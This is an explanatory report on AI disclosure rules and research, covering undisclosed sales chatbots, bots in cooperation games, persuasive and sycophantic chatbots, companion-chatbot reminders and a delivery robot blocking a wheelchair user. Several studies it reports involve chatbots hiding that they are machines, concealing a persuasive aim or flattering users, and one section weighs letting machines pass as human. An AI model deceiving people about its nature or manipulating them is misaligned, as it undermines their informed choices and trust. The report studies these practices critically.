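### What the woman at the kerb can ask for

These laws offer little help to the woman in the wheelchair who couldn't get onto the pavement because a delivery robot was blocking her way. They are all written for cases where an institution has made a decision about a particular person, usually someone who applied for something. The woman hadn't applied for anything, and the robot would have waited in the same place whoever was crossing.

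Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers the systems listed in Annex III, which does not include delivery robots. Cars, drones and machinery are listed in another part of the Act and are left almost entirely to their own safety laws. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to that part so that manufacturers would not have to comply with two sets of rules. The Commission must add the AI Act's safety requirements to machinery law by August 2028, but Article 86 is not one of the provisions it has to add.

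Data protection law offers her a little more. If the robot filmed her and the firm can identify her in the footage, she can ask for a copy of her data under Article 15. The footage might show that the camera had seen her, unless the firm had already overwritten it. Getting the reasons would be harder, because a court would have to accept that a robot standing still had made a decision about her with significant effects. Being stranded in traffic is significant enough, but the robot's software had probably not decided anything about her in particular.

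US credit law protects people who apply for credit. Colorado's law lists areas such as housing, insurance and health care, but not the use of machines on pavements.

If the robot had knocked her over, she could have sued for her injuries, and under the EU's new product liability rules a court could have ordered the manufacturer to disclose evidence about how the robot worked. Because the robot only kept her waiting among the cars, she has no injury to sue over and can only write to the firm and hope for an answer.

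## Do disclosures and explanations help the people who receive them?

A bank's letter explaining why it refused a woman a loan could help her in three ways. She might learn something true about the decision, change her behavior, such as by paying off a debt before she reapplies, or get the refusal reversed because the letter reveals a mistake in her file. Any of these can happen without the others. People can understand a notice without changing what they do, and someone with good grounds for a complaint may find nobody willing to hear it.

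Most experiments have measured what people believe or do after a disclosure, and very few have measured whether anyone got a wrong corrected.

### Customers who learn that the caller is a machine

The largest effect comes from sales calls. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a highly structured call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were machines sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

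Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and their calls were shorter. They thought it was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. So people care whether a caller is a machine, as Google's trouble with early versions of Duplex had suggested. But the experiment measured sales, which matter to the company, and a customer who cuts short a sales call may have saved money.

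The penalty was smaller when the chatbot disclosed later in the call, but late disclosure has the same fault as Duplex's first calls, and EU guidance rules it out. The penalty was also smaller among customers who had used AI before, which suggests that it has shrunk since 2019, because far more people have now talked to a chatbot.

A later field experiment found a smaller effect. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform whose automated dispatcher telephones drivers. Among 11,000 drivers, disclosing at the start of the call that the dispatcher was automated made a response about 11% less likely. This figure is hard to compare with the earlier one, which concerns purchases rather than responses, and drivers looking for work have a reason to stay on the line. The paper's manuscript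 number dates from 2022, so the dispatcher is older than current voice systems.

Xu and colleagues also gave the dispatcher interjections and filler words, much like Duplex's "um". Conversations became 24.9% longer, and drivers were 10.1% more likely to say they would take an order. The fillers helped even when the dispatcher had disclosed that it was a machine. Drivers also told the human-sounding version more about themselves. The drivers who received the disclosure were not deceived, but a company could use human mannerisms to undo some of the caution its own notice produces.

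### Playing a game against a bot

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. In one recent version, both earn 30 points if they cooperate and 17 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 37 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player more in any single round, but two players who keep cooperating earn more over time.

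*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 people recruited online played at least 50 rounds of a game. About half played another person, and the rest played a learning program called S++. The researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about their partner and lied to the others, so that they could separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what people believed about the partner.

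People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the program and 41% with a human. But they cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot, whether or not it was one. Disclosing that the program was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated its advantage over a human partner. The prejudice was not detectable in the first round but was clear by the second, and it persisted through 50 rounds of decent treatment. The researchers told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this made no difference.

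This conflict between transparency and efficiency is more troubling than a lost sale because knowing the truth probably left people with less money. Players who cooperated more tended to earn more (the correlation was 0.58 in games against bots).

Seven years later, the result no longer holds for machines that can talk. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 234 people, most of whom played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and knew it was an AI. Without conversation, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. A chat before each game raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. People who chatted with another human before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less often than those who chatted with the AI, though this gap had faded by the last three games.

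The experiment does not rule out a smaller drop in cooperation when people know they are playing a machine. No group played a human in silence, so it cannot show whether people still cooperate less with a silent machine when they know what it is, as they did in 2019. Anwar and Georgalos cite several studies from 2025 in which people cooperated less when they knew they faced an AI. GPT-5.2 was also easy to cooperate with, because it cooperated on its first move in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. People might have cooperated with it even more if they had thought it was human. Testing this would require disguising it, as the earlier researchers disguised S++.

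People also used different strategies with the AI. Always cooperating, whatever the other player did, was the most common strategy against the AI and fitted 40% of players, compared with 15% of those facing a human, where the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Cooperation broke down in so few games that the data don't clearly distinguish these strategies. If the difference is real, the danger has reversed since 2019, because a company could exploit people who keep cooperating with its machine after it stops cooperating with them.

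### Labels on arguments

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether people resist an argument once they know that AI wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* reports that 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from chance.

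Nearly everyone who saw the label believed, correctly, that AI had written the message, compared with only 31% of those who saw no label. But the label didn't change how people responded to the argument.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) surveys earlier studies, which had more mixed results. In one, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But rating an argument as less persuasive is different from resisting it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) draws a similar distinction from more recent work, in which disclosure changed how people evaluated AI content more readily than it changed what they chose or shared.

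For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat live with a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chats took place in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's Article 50 began to apply. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the notice varied.

| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points out of 100 |
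|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| A label stating that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

Few people could have learned anything from the plain label, because at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who mistake a machine for a human, like the users of ChangeMyView. Gallegos and colleagues tested this better, because most of their readers who saw no label had not realised that the author was a machine.

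Neither result shows that the label did not help people, since readers need not discount an argument about student athletes just because a machine wrote it. A label should matter more for personal testimony, such as the invented survivor's. Gallegos and colleagues tested only arguments based on evidence and experts, and they expect labels to reduce persuasion more when messages sound more personal.

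The third notice had a much larger effect. It quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. People who read it argued back more, judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which part of the notice caused this. The order to conceal may have contributed a lot, since most people dislike learning that someone planned to deceive them. If so, a notice from an honest campaign, which would have no such order to quote, would make the campaign's chatbot less persuasive, but by a smaller amount. A dishonest campaign could lie about its purpose, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such notices to be binding and open to audit.

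A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear can influence them even when they have been explicitly warned about it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything they measured. A second banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third added that this could damage users' relationships. These two warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but did not make people less sure that they had been in the right or more willing to make amends.

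One explanation Ibrahim and colleagues consider is that people think general warnings apply to other people but not to them. The notice in the policy experiment was harder to dismiss because it named the position the chatbot would defend. Another possible reason is that most people have less at stake in a policy than in a quarrel with a sister. Both explanations suggest that a disclosure should describe what the machine is trying to do in the current conversation, though neither has been tested directly.

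### When people admit to using AI

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on disclosing the use of AI, which is different from a machine disclosing what it is. The experiments covered supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds, and had more than 5,000 participants according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In every experiment, participants trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who did not disclose it. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Participants with a favourable attitude to technology also trusted those who disclosed less, but the difference was smaller.

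People who used AI lost even more trust when somebody else exposed them than when they disclosed it themselves. A doctor who drafts her letters with a chatbot therefore keeps the most trust if she says nothing and nobody finds out, which is a problem for any rule that relies on honesty. Compulsory disclosure would at least stop honest doctors from losing patients to secretive ones. It might also discourage useful work with AI that a human has properly checked, so the results give some support to the EU's exemptions for reviewed text. It is unclear whether the loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common, according to an article from the University of Arizona.

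### Reminders and notice fatigue

The American companion chatbot laws are based on the assumption that repeatedly reminding users that their companion is not human will make them less dependent on it. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo disputed this in a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point out that users already know they are talking to a chatbot and become attached anyway. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes the same pattern among people who turn to chatbots when lonely or sad.

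Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders that a chatbot isn't human could do harm. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, so a reminder might encourage them to confide more, and confiding strengthens attachment. An isolated person may also feel more alone when reminded that her only source of support is not a person. They fear that in the most extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

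These are inferences from related research, not results from a trial of the reminders themselves. They do show that legislators have ordered millions of reminders without good evidence that they work. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want others to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and what wording is best. The states' different intervals make such a study easier. If the companies share their data, researchers could compare teenagers reminded every hour in one state with those reminded every three hours in another.

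Repetition may also stop people from noticing. Almost all the experiments on notices last a single session, so they cannot measure this. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), a paper on officials and others who use algorithmic advice, offers a formula that would suit notices too:

τₜ = δₜ + Δₜ

Here τₜ is the effect at time t on people who have had repeated exposure, δₜ is the immediate effect without the earlier exposure, and Δₜ is the change due to habituation. Suppose a reminder leads 20 in 100 new users to end a long session, but only 5 in 100 of those who have seen it daily for a month. Then δₜ is 20, Δₜ is −15 and τₜ is 5. A regulator needs to know τₜ, but a one-day experiment would measure only δₜ.

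There is little direct evidence that people tire of AI notices. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people and inferred that they had stopped noticing warnings at the top of a text about AI. Those who had seen such a warning rated its influence at 3.11 out of 5, but those who had seen none rated it at 3.12, so the question can hardly have measured the warning's influence. The placement of the warning had no significant effect.

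Shortening a notice may not make it less tiring to read. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) reports an experiment that tracked people's eyes as they read news articles. One-line disclosures of AI use demanded the most attention, while detailed ones differed little from no disclosure. The single line probably left readers wondering how AI had been used. A chatbot's notice only has to tell people that they are talking to a machine, so one line may be enough there.

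### Explanations and the sense of being treated fairly

Experiments on explanations have mostly measured whether people think a decision is fair. *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies, run in the laboratory and online, using invented cases in which a program had refused someone a loan or a promotion, raised their car insurance premium, moved them off an overbooked flight or frozen their bank account. The explanations came in four styles, including a list of how much each input counted and a statement of which changes would have altered the result. Participants then judged how just the decision was.

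The style of explanation mattered mainly to people who saw several styles and could compare them. Among people who saw one style repeatedly, differences between the cases hid any effect of the style. A real borrower receives only one letter, so a more useful style of explanation may not make her feel more fairly treated.

A feeling of fairness is also a risky goal for a bank. Binns and colleagues warn that an explanation could raise people's sense of justice by playing on their biases. Even an empty explanation may do this. In a well-known 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier when she gave an empty reason, that she had to make copies, than when she gave none, so long as the favour was small. In a similar 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues, 30 participants using a program that recommended food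 reported about as much trust after empty explanations as after real ones. The sample is too small to establish that the two work equally well, but the result is a good reason not to judge explanations by how much trust they produce.

Real information can also make it harder for people to catch a machine's mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a statistical model. Some could see how the model worked, and others saw only its estimates. People who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. But they did not follow those estimates more closely, and they were worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

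Those participants used the model to judge flats they knew little about. A borrower who has been refused a loan knows her own income better than the bank does. If the letter gives the figures the bank used, she may catch errors that the participants would have missed.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) had 267 participants judge an imaginary loan decision to test what explanations add when people can also contest a decision or when a human oversees it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) treats this result as a challenge to common assumptions about human involvement. The result should worry legislators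 who rely on human oversight to reassure people, although a study of this size could have missed a small effect.

*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) criticises other studies for treating explanations as ends in themselves. To contest a decision, people may need to know why an institution built and adopted the program, as well as what it calculated in their case. In later interviews by Yurrita and colleagues, 21 people who had rented out their homes asked for help making sense of decisions, support in contesting them and a clear account of who was responsible. An explanation of the output would only partly help them make sense of a decision, and would not meet the other two requests.

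### Getting the decision changed

A person can feel that a loan procedure is fair and still be wrongly refused a loan. None of the experiments above counted how many wrong decisions were corrected, which is what a refused applicant cares about most.

A bank or benefit office could test whether explanations help people challenge mistaken refusals. For a fortnight, before correcting refusals that its own auditors had found to be mistaken, it would send the applicants different letters. Some would get only the refusal, some would also get the reasons, and some would get the reasons and the phone number of an official who could reverse the decision. The office would then count how many people in each group noticed the mistake, complained and got it fixed, and afterwards correct the remaining cases. If the reasons helped only the people who also had the number, a right to an explanation alone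 would help people much less than its supporters hope.

The closest evidence comes from human complaint handlers. Temple University's *Two-sided Impacts of Identity Disclosure in e-Customer Service Platforms* describes two field experiments by Jaehwuen Jung on an online complaint platform. Staff who knew that customers could see their identities responded faster and more effectively, and the customers were more satisfied. This supports disclosing who is responsible for a machine, and suggests that the useful name may be that of the employee who handles the complaint.

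Identifying staff also led to prejudice when it revealed their ethnic background. Customers preferred staff from the majority, and some minority customers disliked staff of their own ethnicity. A staff number that a supervisor could trace might keep employees careful without inviting this prejudice, though employees may be more careful only when they are known by name.

### If people are better off not knowing

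The hardest question about disclosure is whether to require it when it leaves people worse off. If people in the cooperation game earn more when they take a bot for a human, then a rule that makes the bot identify itself reduces their earnings. Anwar and Georgalos cite evidence that a reply also makes people feel less heard once they learn that an AI wrote it, so a lonely person might sincerely prefer not to be told.

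Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues seriously considered the case for letting machines hide that they are machines. They thought the people who deal with the machines had to make that choice, since anything else would violate their autonomy and dignity. But a machine cannot ask for permission to pass as human without revealing what it is, so people would have to agree in advance to a general policy of being deceived. The researchers compared such a policy to orchestras auditioning musicians behind a screen, which keeps the jury from favouring men and helps it choose better players.

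The comparison with orchestra auditions leaves out that everyone on the jury knows about the screen. A help desk that copied the orchestras would tell customers that they might get a person or a machine and would not find out which. Customers who accepted that would not be misled, and they might keep some of the benefit of not knowing. EU guidance leaves little room for this, because a notice has to be about the particular conversation. That rule seems right for strangers on the telephone, but perhaps too strict for adults who deliberately chose such a service.

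Without such consent, the usual reply is that the duty rests on respect, not benefit. A doctor tells a patient her diagnosis even if she would sleep better not knowing, because it is her life and her decision. On this view, people should be told even if cooperation falls by ten points. Mittelstadt, one of the researchers who proposed counterfactual explanations, took a similar view in response to the 2019 experiment. He told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hoped "we default to a right to know in most situations", or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

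The reply is persuasive for the first notice. Also, a fall in sales or cooperation does not show that people would rather not have known. Experimenters could tell them the truth afterwards and ask whether they would have wanted to know. Many of the customers in the sales experiment might have been glad of the warning.

Respect is a much weaker reason for repeated reminders. An adult who knows that her companion is a machine already has the information, and telling her again every three hours treats her as someone who cannot remember it. Reminders therefore have to be justified by their benefits, which nobody has demonstrated. If trials found that reminders made lonely adults feel worse, legislators should let those adults switch them off. Protecting children can justify measures that respect for an adult's choice would not, but this supports reminders only if they actually protect children.

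The reason for a duty to explain also affects what the duty requires. If a bank owes borrowers explanations out of respect, it must not give them empty ones, even if those would increase their trust in the bank. If the purpose is to help borrowers correct mistakes, the bank should test its letters and remove anything that makes mistakes harder to see.

### People who were only passing by

The people in these experiments were customers, drivers, players, readers, chatbot users and imaginary applicants. The machine or the researchers addressed all of them directly, by voice, on a screen or in a text. None was a bystander, such as a neighbour under a drone or a pedestrian in a robot's way. The surveys on lights for driverless cars measured what the public wanted, not what a light would do for a cyclist.

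Results from telephone experiments may not apply to robots in the street. A person who loses patience with a machine on the telephone can hang up, but a woman in a wheelchair has to wait if a robot is blocking the kerb ramp. She already knows that it is a robot, so experiments on telling people they are dealing with a machine are not relevant to her. The useful questions for her are whether she can read a number on its side, whether somebody answers when she rings, and how long the robot takes to move.

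A city that licenses delivery robots could cheaply test whether disclosures help people. It could require half the fleet to carry a large identification number and a telephone line to a human operator, and the other half to carry only the firm's name. Observers would record how often robots blocked people's way, how many of those people reached somebody, and how quickly the robots moved aside. They should check the same kerbs a month later, because an apology is of little use to someone who needs the ramp if another robot is blocking it.
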